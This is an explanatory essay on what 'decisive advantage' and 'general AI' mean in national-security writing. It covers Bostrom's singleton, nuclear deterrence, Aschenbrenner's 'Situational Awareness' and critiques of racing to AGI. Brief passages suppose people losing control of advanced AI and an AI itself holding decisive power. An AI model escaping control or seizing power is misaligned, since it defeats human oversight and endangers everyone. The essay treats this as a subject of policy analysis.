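# What "decisive advantage" and "general AI" mean in national-security writing on AI

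## The terms: decisive advantage, general AI and narrow AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match or exceed people at nearly every kind of mental work. Since 2023, writers on national security have often claimed that the first state to build it will gain a "decisive advantage" over all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine and contrasts it with two competing expectations. One is that people will lose control of the most advanced systems, probably with fatal results. The other is that AI will take over much human work without enabling any one state to prevail over the rest.

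The claim that general AI brings a decisive advantage uses two terms with no settled meaning. A "decisive" advantage may mean one that wins a war in a few weeks or one that permanently ends competition between states. "General" AI may mean a program that does most office jobs or a machine that outthinks humanity as a whole. Two people can therefore agree with the claim but expect very different outcomes.

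### Bostrom's term and the singleton

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", a far more demanding condition than being the strongest country. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, domination may also require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. By that standard neither the United States nor Russia has the advantage today, although each could devastate the other. Whether a technology is sufficient also depends on the period, since one that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not do so now.

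Bostrom's question concerned whichever project led the development of machine intelligence, which could be a company's laboratory or a government programme. The AI itself could also hold the advantage. National-security writers usually treat a state as the holder. The difference matters because a laboratory with a decisive strategic advantage would also have it over its own government.

The holder of a decisive lead in AI might use its technology to stop everyone else from catching up, and Bostrom thinks this could create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine or a moral code that everyone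 has reason to adopt and enforce would all qualify. He adds that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. He thinks a singleton could end arms races, but that if it went wrong, the whole of civilisation would go wrong with it.

Bostrom also separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. The blogger pimpale disagrees and, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, makes political will part of the definition, one of several later revisions to it. The difference matters in practice because a weapon that kills almost everyone on Earth might serve a terrorist group's purposes, but a democratic government would never use it and would gain little from a threat that nobody expected it to carry out.

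### Nuclear weapons and the power to hurt

The main obstacle to a state dominating the world is nuclear retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still hit back with nuclear weapons. When two countries both have one, neither can gain by attacking, a condition that strategists call mutual assured destruction.

Strategists sort nuclear strikes by target. As pimpale explains, a countervalue strike, the usual form of retaliation, aims at what a country values, such as its cities and food supply. A counterforce strike aims at the enemy's military forces, above all its missile silos, bomber bases and command systems. A decapitation strike is a counterforce strike aimed only at the leadership, so that nobody is left to order retaliation. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack, with or without decapitation, that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate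 meaningfully. An attacker could also try to blunt retaliation after its launch, with missile defences or shelters for its own population.

An attempt to neutralise a nuclear arsenal must be nearly perfect to succeed. If a country has 300 deliverable warheads and an attacker destroys 99 percent of them, the remaining three could still destroy three cities. The physicist Gubrud argues in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that a defence against nuclear missiles must be nearly perfect, because a single missile that gets through can do unacceptable damage. His conference paper covers AI and molecular manufacturing, the idea of tiny machines that assemble products atom by atom. Cold War strategists thought missile submarines were a stabilising force because nobody could be sure of finding them all.

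The theory of retaliation as a kind of power is older than the debate about AI. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces the modern study of the subject to *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force, which means taking something regardless of the enemy's wishes, from coercion, which means threatening pain so that the enemy hands it over. Schelling gives the example of a policeman, who can knock a man unconscious by force alone. To walk him to jail, the policeman needs a painful hold that eases as long as the man uses his own legs.

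Coercion therefore depends on conditions that force does not. The victim must know what the coercer wants and believe that giving way will spare him the harm. Giving way must also be less bad for him than the harm. But coercion can achieve more, because force can accomplish only what does not need the victim's cooperation.

Schelling wrote, "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." This distinction bears on nearly every claim about AI and military power. One army can be stronger only if the other is weaker, but two countries can both have the full power to hurt each other. Before 1945, an army usually had to win before it could do its worst to the enemy's population. With nuclear weapons, a country could inflict terrible harm without winning first, and winning would not protect it from suffering such harm.

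Schelling allows an exception. Two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but only the slower one has to die. Similarly, if nuclear weapons are easy to destroy on the ground, each side has a reason to strike first. When adherents of the dominance doctrine mean a disarming strike, they are claiming that AI will make one side fast enough to destroy the other's weapons before they can be used.

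### Five kinds of advantage

National-security writers use "decisive" for at least five different things.

A disarming first strike is the most dramatic of them. Gubrud imagines sabotage devices the size of small insects that secretly enter a rival's territory and disable its weapons at critical points, all at the same moment.

Coercive leverage is the ability to make others comply by threat or inducement without having to disarm them. In Schelling's account of the Mexican War of 1847, the American army held Mexico City and traded it back for the territory the United States wanted, with little further violence. Leverage can also come from having something others need. Gubrud expects countries that cannot develop advanced technology themselves to depend on those that can, and he warns that they may have to make political concessions for access.

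Economic dominance means a share of world output, or of key industries, so large that rivals cannot compete. A country would have it if its automated shipyards and machine-tool plants supplied most of the world at prices no foreign firm could match.

Permanent lock-in means that a position can no longer be reversed. A state that shut down every foreign AI programme, and could keep them shut indefinitely, would have locked in its lead over other states. A dictator whose surveillance caught every conspiracy at its start would have locked in power at home.

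Battlefield superiority is the ability to win conventional wars with few losses while the enemy's nuclear deterrent, if it has one, stays intact. The standard example is the American-led victory over Iraq in 1991, which Gubrud calls a one-sided "turkey shoot". He thinks Pentagon planners drew overly broad lessons from it. Iraq was outnumbered, had no allies or nuclear weapons, and fought with weapons a generation old, so its defeat did not show how the coalition's arsenal would fare against an equal.

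Each of these can exist without the others. A state with battlefield superiority over a nuclear power could destroy its air force and surround its armies but would still face its nuclear missiles, so it would probably stop well short of the enemy's capital. Economic dominance doesn't disarm an enemy either. A poor country with a few dozen nuclear missiles that an attacker cannot find has little to fear from an invasion by a rich one. The rich country could gain leverage by refusing to trade, but only as long as meeting its demands would hurt the poor country less than the embargo does.

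The early Cold War shows how a military lead can fail to last. As pimpale recounts it, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths, and the opportunity dwindled as the Soviet Union acquired bombers and then intercontinental missiles. There may not have been much of an opportunity to begin with, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a large part of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and the first few atomic bombs might not have broken it.

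Lock-in, for its part, needs no war. Bostrom's singleton could come about by agreement, or through a gradual convergence of values.

Many writers nonetheless do not distinguish between the senses. In the doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, "decisive strategic advantage" covers military and economic dominance, cheap strikes that neutralise every opponent, and the position from which the leader can halt all other AI programmes by threat. According to the doctrine, an unassailable world order then follows. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay critical of racing, treats the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner's phrase "decisive economic and military advantage" as equivalent to Bostrom's term, despite the different wording.

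The different meanings of "decisive advantage" can reasonably be merged when the lead is very large. A state a century ahead of the rest in every technology could presumably both disarm them and outproduce them, and it would matter little which it did first. The distinctions matter a great deal with a lead of two or three years, which might be enough to win a conventional war but far too small to find every submarine. Much of the disagreement over the term is therefore about how large the lead will be. pimpale expects systems of the current type to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, with several projects advancing at once, and considers a decisive strategic advantage less likely for that reason.

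### General AI, superintelligence and narrow AI

Gubrud's 1997 paper contains one of the earliest definitions of artificial general intelligence, which came out of a discussion of war. He defines it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. The systems need not be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in jobs that range from running a mine to piloting an aircraft or planning a battle.

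Gubrud cared because he thought people set the limit on military production. They tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and each takes twenty years to educate. Software does not tire, and a government could copy it as fast as it could build computers to run it. Gubrud argues that once machines replace brains throughout, a government will have an arms industry and a war machine that it can order into action "without delay or resistance".

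He thought it unlikely that any nation would gain a decisive lead in molecular manufacturing, since nuclear weapons would go on deterring attack for a long time and rivals would be hurrying to catch up. Politicians might also not dare to attack a large arsenal. He says most of his points apply to advanced AI as well. He feared an arms race between near equals, driven by each side's suspicion that the other might pull ahead. So although he defined AGI for students of international security, he was sceptical of the advantage that later writers attach to it.

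Later definitions moved away from war. METR's *AGI*, a short guide by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collects several. The charter of the AI company OpenAI (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging", where a system matches unskilled people in non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", where it outperforms every skilled person. Systems such as ChatGPT already counted as emerging AGI on that scale, though where the far stronger systems of 2026 belong is a separate question. METR reserves the term for AI that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months.

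These definitions cover different systems. A system could outperform people at most paid work, which would satisfy OpenAI's charter, but be useless for planning an amphibious landing, which would fail Gubrud's test. An emerging AGI in DeepMind's sense could do neither job well. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, uses AGI as a synonym for superintelligence, which it describes as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. Most writers distinguish the two, using "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a stage that may come some time after general AI. An officer who follows the Marine Corps article and an economist who follows OpenAI's charter could therefore both predict that "AGI" will change the balance of power but be referring to events years apart.

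The choice of definition can also make a prediction about AGI true automatically. METR lists some definitions based on economic effects, including thresholds of $100 billion in profits and 10 percent annual growth in world output. If AGI is defined by such growth, it will bring large economic gains by definition, though which country would receive them is still open. Gubrud's definition similarly makes usefulness in every phase of military operations a condition of being AGI, which leaves only the size of the resulting lead to argue over.

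Narrow AI is AI built for, or limited to, one task or field, such as picking out targets in drone footage or predicting the structure of proteins. Narrow systems can be far better than any person at what they do. Being widely used does not make a system general. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because the whole economy uses it, even though it has no intelligence. A country could transform its factories and army with many narrow tools without ever owning a general system.

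### How AI would produce the advantage

AI could produce a decisive advantage in two ways. It could be used directly, to break into an enemy's networks, fly drones or plan a military campaign. It could also be used in research, to invent something that gives the advantage, such as a new weapon, a better factory or a more capable AI.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made an early case that a state could gain a decisive advantage by using AI for research. Shulman (2011) starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in an accelerating cycle. He imagines a state that has sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years and uses it to speed up all its research. Rivals a few months behind could then be many generations behind in technology. He argues that one generation of weapons is unlikely to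 be decisive against the one just before it, but that a gap of many generations might let the leader "safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals".

As a hypothetical example, if AI made research fifty times as fast, a six-month lead would contain twenty-five years of work at the old pace. The weak point in this reasoning is the step from research to weapons. Critics argue, as Pimpale reports, that a wonder weapon may need physical experiments and a great deal of power, and that armed forces must then fit it into what they already have. If these steps stay near their old pace, the leader would end its six months with twenty-five years' worth of designs and very little hardware. Every claim of this type therefore depends heavily on whether AI would speed up building and testing as much as it speeds up thinking.

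Direct use avoids that difficulty because a hacking program does not need a factory. However, the reach of direct use is limited to what existing networks and weapons allow.

A last distinction is between the claim that general AI would be sufficient for a decisive advantage and the claim that it would be necessary. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose that a narrow system, trained only to pick out the sound of submarines from ocean noise, could locate every missile boat that a rival has at sea. A general AI that could do the same might then be sufficient for a disarming strike, but it would not be necessary, and a government that wanted the strike would do better to fund sonar research. Arguments for racing to build general AI first usually need some form of the necessity claim, or at least the claim that a general system would provide the advantage sooner or more cheaply.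 Writers defend the necessity claim much less often than the sufficiency claim, perhaps because the two are easy to confuse.

A reader can put four questions to any text that promises a decisive advantage from AI:

1. Which advantage does the writer mean?
2. Which AI does the writer mean?
3. Would the AI produce the advantage by direct use or by research use?
4. Does the writer argue that this AI is sufficient for the advantage, or also that it is necessary?

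"The first nation to achieve AGI will hold a decisive military advantage for generations" is an invented sentence, but a familiar type. The word "military" excludes purely economic dominance, but leaves open whether the nation could disarm its rivals or only defeat them, as in the 1991 Gulf War. "For generations" adds that the advantage will last, without explaining why. "AGI" could mean OpenAI's capable office worker or the Marine Corps article's superior intellect, and the sentence doesn't explain how either would produce the advantage. It presents AGI as sufficient for a decisive advantage, but a hurried reader will probably assume AGI is also necessary and conclude that a nation without it can't have such an advantage.

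An author who had answers to all four questions would have to write something longer, such as "A state with two years' sole use of AI that does weapons research at expert level could design sensors that locate missile submarines, build enough of them to disarm its rivals, and then prevent those rivals from rearming; no narrower system could design the sensors." This is clumsier and much easier to dispute, because naval engineers could challenge the two years and anyone who makes sonar software could challenge the last clause.

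## "Situational Awareness" (2024): several kinds of advantage in one chapter

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. Its chapter on rival states, "The Free World Must Prevail", opens with "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." Aschenbrenner then describes all five of the advantages distinguished above, usually without marking where he moves from one to the next.

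He has superintelligence in mind. He uses "AGI" for something more modest, roughly a remote worker as intelligent as the smartest humans. In an earlier chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he writes that human-level systems would "simply be a more efficient version of what we already know". AGI matters to him because it could do AI research. He expects there will be enough computer chips to run perhaps 100 million copies of an automated researcher, which could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less and so produce superintelligence.

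"Situational Awareness" distinguishes less carefully between AGI and superintelligence in its chapter on rival states, where the race is "to AGI" and a country months behind "on AGI" might never catch up. Anyone who doubts that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence can accept everything the essay says about superintelligence and still see much less reason to hurry towards AGI.

### From the Gulf War to a dictator's police

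Aschenbrenner starts with battlefield superiority, using the 1991 Gulf War as his example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally want three or five times as many troops as entrenched defenders. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's dead at 292, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and its tank losses at 31, compared with more than 3,000. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He says that none of this technology was "godlike" and that a lead in superintelligence could produce an equally one-sided result.

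He then goes further, arguing that the advantage would probably be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". Better sensor networks could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the adversary's country, locate its nuclear forces and sabotage them. If any missiles were launched, the leader could fire thousands of interceptors, built in robot factories, at each one. He also mentions possible inventions beyond these, such as a way to deactivate every warhead remotely. Here "decisive" means that the leader could destroy a nuclear rival's military power without serious casualties of its own.

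"Situational Awareness" mentions coercion by threat several times, but never at length. Aschenbrenner warns that rogue states could use superintelligence to "threaten annihilation", and he wonders what new biological weapons North Korea might use to hold other countries hostage. His most specific example is in a passage on what the first superintelligences could do before anyone had deployed them widely, which lists hacking that shuts down whole militaries, small drone swarms that "threaten instant death for every opposing leader, official, and their families", and bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups or whose cure the attacker withholds. The drones are a threat in Schelling's sense, because they give the attacker more leverage before they strike than after. Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss whether such a threat would work. The leaders would have to believe that giving in would call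 the drones off, and a nuclear state could authorise its officers in advance to launch if the leadership died.

He also describes a milder form of leverage. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and to share the peaceful benefits with them, if they accept nonproliferation and safety rules. In *The Project*, the next chapter, he compares a similar offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, and adds a commitment not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accept.

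The economic advantage depends on robots. Aschenbrenner thinks that once machines can do all labour, growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year, and within a decade at most the leaders' output would far exceed everyone else's. In the earlier chapter he suggests 30 percent a year and quite possibly several doublings in a single year. He supports this with the economist Robin Hanson's history of growth, in which the world economy took 860 years to double under farming, 58 in the age of science and commerce and 15 under modern industry. Much of the new output would be military, so economic dominance is partly a means to the advantages already described.

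The last advantage is over a ruler's own citizens. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator with millions of robot police, AI systems that check each person for signs of dissent, nearly perfect lie detection and an army programmed to obey one man. No dictatorship has been permanent so far, but this one would have nothing to fear from coups or rebellions. (He hints at lock-in between states too, in a footnote about rivals left "permanently in the dust".)

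A dictator doesn't need a lead over other countries to lock in his rule at home. He could acquire superintelligence five years after the United States and still use it on his own population. An American victory in the race would protect his subjects only if the United States then kept the technology from him, which would take leverage or force. Aschenbrenner sees this danger in the United States too. He writes that superintelligence will give whoever wields it the power to crush opposition, and he hopes Americans will resist the temptation out of respect for their constitutional tradition.

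### How long a lead

The lead that Aschenbrenner thinks sufficient changes with the kind of advantage, although not in the direction one might expect.

| Advantage | Lead in superintelligence | Precedent he offers |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefield superiority | One to three years | The Gulf War of 1991 |
| Disarming first strike | A couple of years | The interception of an Iranian missile attack on Israel |
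| Shutting down militaries, threatening leaders | Perhaps mere months | The Spanish conquests in the Americas (in the earlier chapter) |
| Economic dominance | None stated; the effect takes up to a decade | Past accelerations of world growth |
| A dictator's lock-in at home | None needed | None; past dictatorships all ended |

Aschenbrenner estimates that disarming a nuclear power would require roughly the same lead as beating an army in the desert, though it is surely harder. He gives the shortest required lead for the most extreme feats, shutting down a whole military or holding its entire leadership hostage.

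Aschenbrenner's figure for the Gulf War comes from his expectation that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, or at least ten years of progress in each calendar year. A lead of two or three years would then equal 20 or 30 years of technology, which is the gap he sees between the coalition and Iraq. By the same calculation, a six-month lead equals about five years of technology, and armies with equipment five years apart are not usually mismatched.

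So the claim about months needs another argument. He suggests that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate AI of roughly human level from AI far beyond it, and that the stronger system might win by hacking alone, without waiting for factories, which is direct use in the terms used earlier. His precedent, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, is Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, which he credits to both better technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning". Cortés also had many thousands of indigenous allies, which fits the point about diplomacy, but smallpox helped him too, and that was not a result of diplomacy.

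In a footnote to the chapter on rival states, however, Aschenbrenner warns of a limited window in which countries will be tempted to disable each other's superintelligence computers, before the leader has turned its AI into a "sufficient physical advantage" such as missile defence or drone swarms. If the first superintelligences could switch off every opposing military by hacking its networks, that window would hardly exist. He may be unsure which account is right (he says "perhaps" about the hacking), but a government would want to know, because its rivals would have time to react only if the leader first needed a physical advantage.

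He also wants the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it can control its systems. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room for this but a two-month lead would not. But the rival gains a month on the United States for every month of the pause. If mere months can decide a war, a six-month pause is an enormous risk, and even a two-year lead leaves less room for one than it seems to.

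### Stealth, hypersonic missiles and "only general AI"

Aschenbrenner comes closest to claiming that only superintelligence could confer these advantages when he contrasts it with stealth and hypersonic missiles. He calls American leadership in such technologies "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary", because a country that falls behind in one or two of them can make up for it in others. But he writes that those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who don't.

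His reason seems to be that superintelligence would produce technologies of every kind. A country with worse stealth aircraft can compensate by buying more air defences or building quieter submarines, but a country without superintelligence would fall behind in all three at once and have no strong field left to compensate with. This is a real difference, and it explains why he treats the race as unlike any ordinary arms competition.

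"Situational Awareness" doesn't establish that a country would need general AI to pull ahead in every field. It compares superintelligence with individual weapons, but showing that general AI is necessary would require comparing it with a large collection of narrow AI systems, such as one for sensors, one for materials and one for drone control. A country with a hundred such tools might gain the same lead.

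The favourite comparison in "Situational Awareness", to nuclear weapons, also raises a problem. "Situational Awareness" says that the world has not seen such a situation since the dawn of the atomic age, and that the military advantage is "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". But the atomic bomb was a device with a single purpose. If it once gave its owners an advantage no one else could match, then a technology does not have to be general to do so.

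A weak country can also use nuclear weapons to compensate for its weakness. North Korea is behind the United States in almost every technology, but its small arsenal does a great deal to make up for that. The claim that a country without superintelligence has no way to compensate is therefore true only if superintelligence can neutralise nuclear arsenals. The contrast with stealth depends on the claim about disarming strikes, so it cannot be used to support that claim.

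Nearly all the means he lists are specialised. Submarine sensors, sabotage drones and missile interceptors each do one job. He expects bioweapons to come from AlphaFold-style simulation, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, is a standard example of narrow AI. The dictator's lie detectors and surveillance software are specialised too. Hacking and political cunning are the exceptions. Persuading generals, which he mentions in the earlier chapter, would presumably take broad ability.

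General ability therefore matters mainly because it can be used in research to invent specialised things. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, gives a worked example with submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress at the old pace by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American *Columbia*-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. The AI might contribute by discovering superconductors that work at higher temperatures, since superconducting instruments can detect the magnetic trace of a metal hull. A broad scientific intelligence could make that discovery, but perhaps so could a program trained only on materials, and the finished detector would be the same. The paper adds that no such breakthrough has been confirmed and that nobody can yet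 measure how much AI speeds up science.

The process also begins with a fairly specialised system. In the earlier chapter, Aschenbrenner responds to doubts that AI can do everything by saying that it needs to automate "just AI research", which he calls a narrow domain. He allows that the first AGIs might be unable to take over other fields fully until the automated researchers have improved them. General superintelligence comes next, followed by sensors, drones and interceptors.

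Aschenbrenner could make a better argument for needing superintelligence. People have to choose a narrow system's target, whereas he expects superintelligence to find "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine". If no human would think to look for the decisive weapon, only a general AI is likely to find it. This argument is reasonable, but nobody can test it in advance, and the mechanisms he describes in detail are ones people have already imagined.

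### What 1991 can and cannot show

The Gulf War is the best-documented evidence in the chapter, but it doesn't directly support the claim about nuclear weapons a few paragraphs later, because the two tasks have different standards of success. The coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying 3,000, and it would still have won if it had lost 300. The success of a strike meant to disarm a nuclear power depends on how many weapons the enemy has left, and the ratio of losses hardly matters.

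The Iranian example has the same weakness. Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defence against an attack by 300 missiles, "99%" of which the defenders intercepted. That rate is excellent against conventional warheads, but if the warheads were nuclear, the remaining 1 percent would be a catastrophe.

The 1991 war did include one task that resembled disarming a nuclear power, the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. According to GulfLINK (1996), a US military website on the war, Iraq fired an average of five Scuds a day in the first ten days. The hunt cut this to about one a day for the remaining 33 days, but never to zero. Iraq fired 40 missiles at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, and one of them killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks on 25 February, three days before the war ended.

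Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, by the count in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, or about 29 for each missile Iraq fired. How many launchers they hit is disputed. *Scud War, Round Three* in the same magazine reports one critic's claim that the air raids "did not destroy a single mobile launcher", while *Round Two* credits commandos on the ground with finding nine launchers under a bridge. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study for the US Air Force, called the hunt the "most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect" of the air campaign, according to the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*.

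In the same war, a lead that Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years produced a rout but didn't stop a few trucks from launching missiles. So a disarming strike needs a larger lead than a conventional victory, or at least a lead in different capabilities. His estimates of the lead required, one to three years for the victory and a couple of years for the strike, don't reflect this.

The Scud hunt doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, though. Iraq had months of warning in which to disperse its launchers, and a surprise attack might catch more of them. As The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is to Stop an Enemy's Missile Launches* points out, sensors, data links and drones have improved greatly since 1991, although North Korea also has far more mobile launchers than Iraq ever had. More importantly, Aschenbrenner proposes separate mechanisms for the nuclear case and doesn't claim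 that it follows from the conventional one. Those mechanisms need support independent of the Gulf War, and the support he offers is a list of plausible inventions.

Even the conventional lesson is open to question. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Stephen Biddle (not the Biddle of *Coercion Theory*) rejects both the usual explanation of the result, superior technology, and its main rival, Iraqi weakness in morale, training and numbers. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, he argues that the interaction between skill and technology best explains why the coalition lost so few people. In his view, better weapons did exceptional damage because the Iraqis handled their forces badly.

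If he is right, the same technological lead would bring a smaller victory over a competent army, and China's army might be competent. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would supply the skill as well as the weapons, by planning campaigns and directing the troops. The 1991 figures don't support that further claim, because the coalition's commanders were human.

### Factories, robots and the pace of production

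The fullest reply to the racing argument is *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They quote the opening of Aschenbrenner's chapter as the essence of the view they oppose, and they use "decisive strategic advantage" in Bostrom's strict sense of complete world domination. For most of the paper they grant that AGI would provide this advantage. When they question that assumption, they point out that its supporters seem to picture a level of AI that would dominate every weaker level, including the one just below it. Such a level may not exist. An AI at step thirty on some scale might overpower a country whose AI is at step fifteen, but not one whose AI is at step twenty-nine.

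Aschenbrenner several times compares superintelligence with "pre-superintelligence militaries", and against those his confidence is easy to understand. But in a race with a lead of one or two years, the rival would soon have superintelligence of its own, and could use it to develop quieter submarines, better hidden launchers and defences against small drones. He does foresee rivals developing weapons that repeatedly upset deterrence, but he treats this as the danger of a close race and gives little reason to think a two-year lead would avoid it.

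Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second doubt is about production. They draw on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on general-purpose technologies to suggest that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Because progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, AI may not, at least in the short term, let a country manufacture weapons fast enough to dominate others, however good its designs are. On this view, a country would need to gain a very large lead quickly, enough to undermine nuclear deterrence through new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions.

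Aschenbrenner had answered this a year earlier by pointing to robot factories. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he says he used to share the worry about robotics. He now thinks the hardware is nearly good enough and the remaining problem is software, which millions of automated AI researchers would be well placed to solve. Factories would at first be run by people, then by AIs directing human workers, and finally be staffed entirely by robots, which could build more factories. He accepts that this might take "a few years", because the robots need testing in the real world and people have to build the first of them.

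The lead is also a few years long, and during those years the leader would have brilliant designs but ordinary factories. The rival would then face the same delay, so the leader would still reach robot factories first, by the length of its original lead.

The value of that head start depends on how fast the factories multiply. If two economies start at equal size, and one begins to grow at 30 percent a year while the other stays at 5 percent for two more years before speeding up, the leader ends up about one and a half times as large, which is far from dominance. If the leader's economy doubled twice a year, the same two years would make it nearly fifteen times as large. Aschenbrenner mentions growth rates at both ends of this range, and only the faster ones would make a two-year lead decisive through production.

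Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the lead might never become that long, because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage or bomb the data centres. They place today's AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Aschenbrenner agrees about the theft and fears the sabotage, and concludes that the government must lock down the laboratories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, doubt that any quick fix could improve security enough within a few months.

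They also consider that an intelligence explosion might open a wide gap before anyone can react. But they think it would also make people more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

They call none of these points conclusive and lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only "modestly". Their illustrative payoff table first gives 4 to a state that races alone and 3 to a state in a world where nobody races. After these doubts, they reduce the 4 to a 3. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but the change matters to the argument because a state whose rival is holding back no longer gains anything by racing.

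## The Manhattan Project recommendation and the language of the US government

On 19 November 2024, five months after "Situational Awareness" appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. The first of the report's 32 recommendations asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American crash programme that built the first atomic bomb. *Questions unasked and unanswered*, a commentary in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, finds little else of note in the report but describes AI policy researchers' phones all lighting up at once over this recommendation.

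### Two standards in one sentence

The commissioners did define AGI, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). The same sentence continues that such systems "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

The two halves of the definition set different standards. A system that was as good as a competent professional at everything, and better at nothing, would meet the first but not the second. The commissioners also didn't specify whose abilities they meant by "human capabilities." If they meant a typical person's, the second half requires far more than the first. If they meant those of the best person in each field, the two standards are nearly the same, and the AI must match the world's best mathematician and its best diplomat.

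"Usurp" is an odd verb here because it means to take someone's place, which a machine could do by being equally good and much cheaper, though most readers probably took the commissioners to mean "surpass". The definition joins its two conditions with "and", so read strictly, a system must meet both, including the harder one. On that reading, the Commission's definition of AGI is far more demanding than the one in OpenAI's charter and close to what most writers call superintelligence. On the looser reading, AGI is a much nearer goal, and Congress would be funding a different programme.

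The commissioners were less explicit about the advantage. Their recommendation describes a race to AGI but not what the United States could do after winning it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that they gave the Pentagon a role in the project, so they evidently saw some military purpose. Elsewhere in the report, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, they judged the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another. That explains why they were worried, but not how AGI would settle the contest.

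Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and an adviser to the head of the defence software company Palantir, came closer to an answer when he told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a modest claim. Britain gained a great deal of power by industrialising first, but it could not disarm the other European states, and several later caught up.

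The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests something much stronger, since that project produced a weapon that no other country had. Readers had to decide which meaning was intended. The Washington Times described the aim as AI that would surpass anything China had created, a standard that a chatbot somewhat better than China's could meet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on deterrence between AI powers, interprets the recommendation as a bid for superintelligence and a strategic monopoly.

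### The conditions in "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied within weeks in *The Manhattan Trap*. They cite the recommendation as a sign that the idea of racing to artificial superintelligence (ASI) was gaining influence in American politics, although they thought it had not yet changed policy much. They believed most politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which the United States could pursue without racing to ASI.

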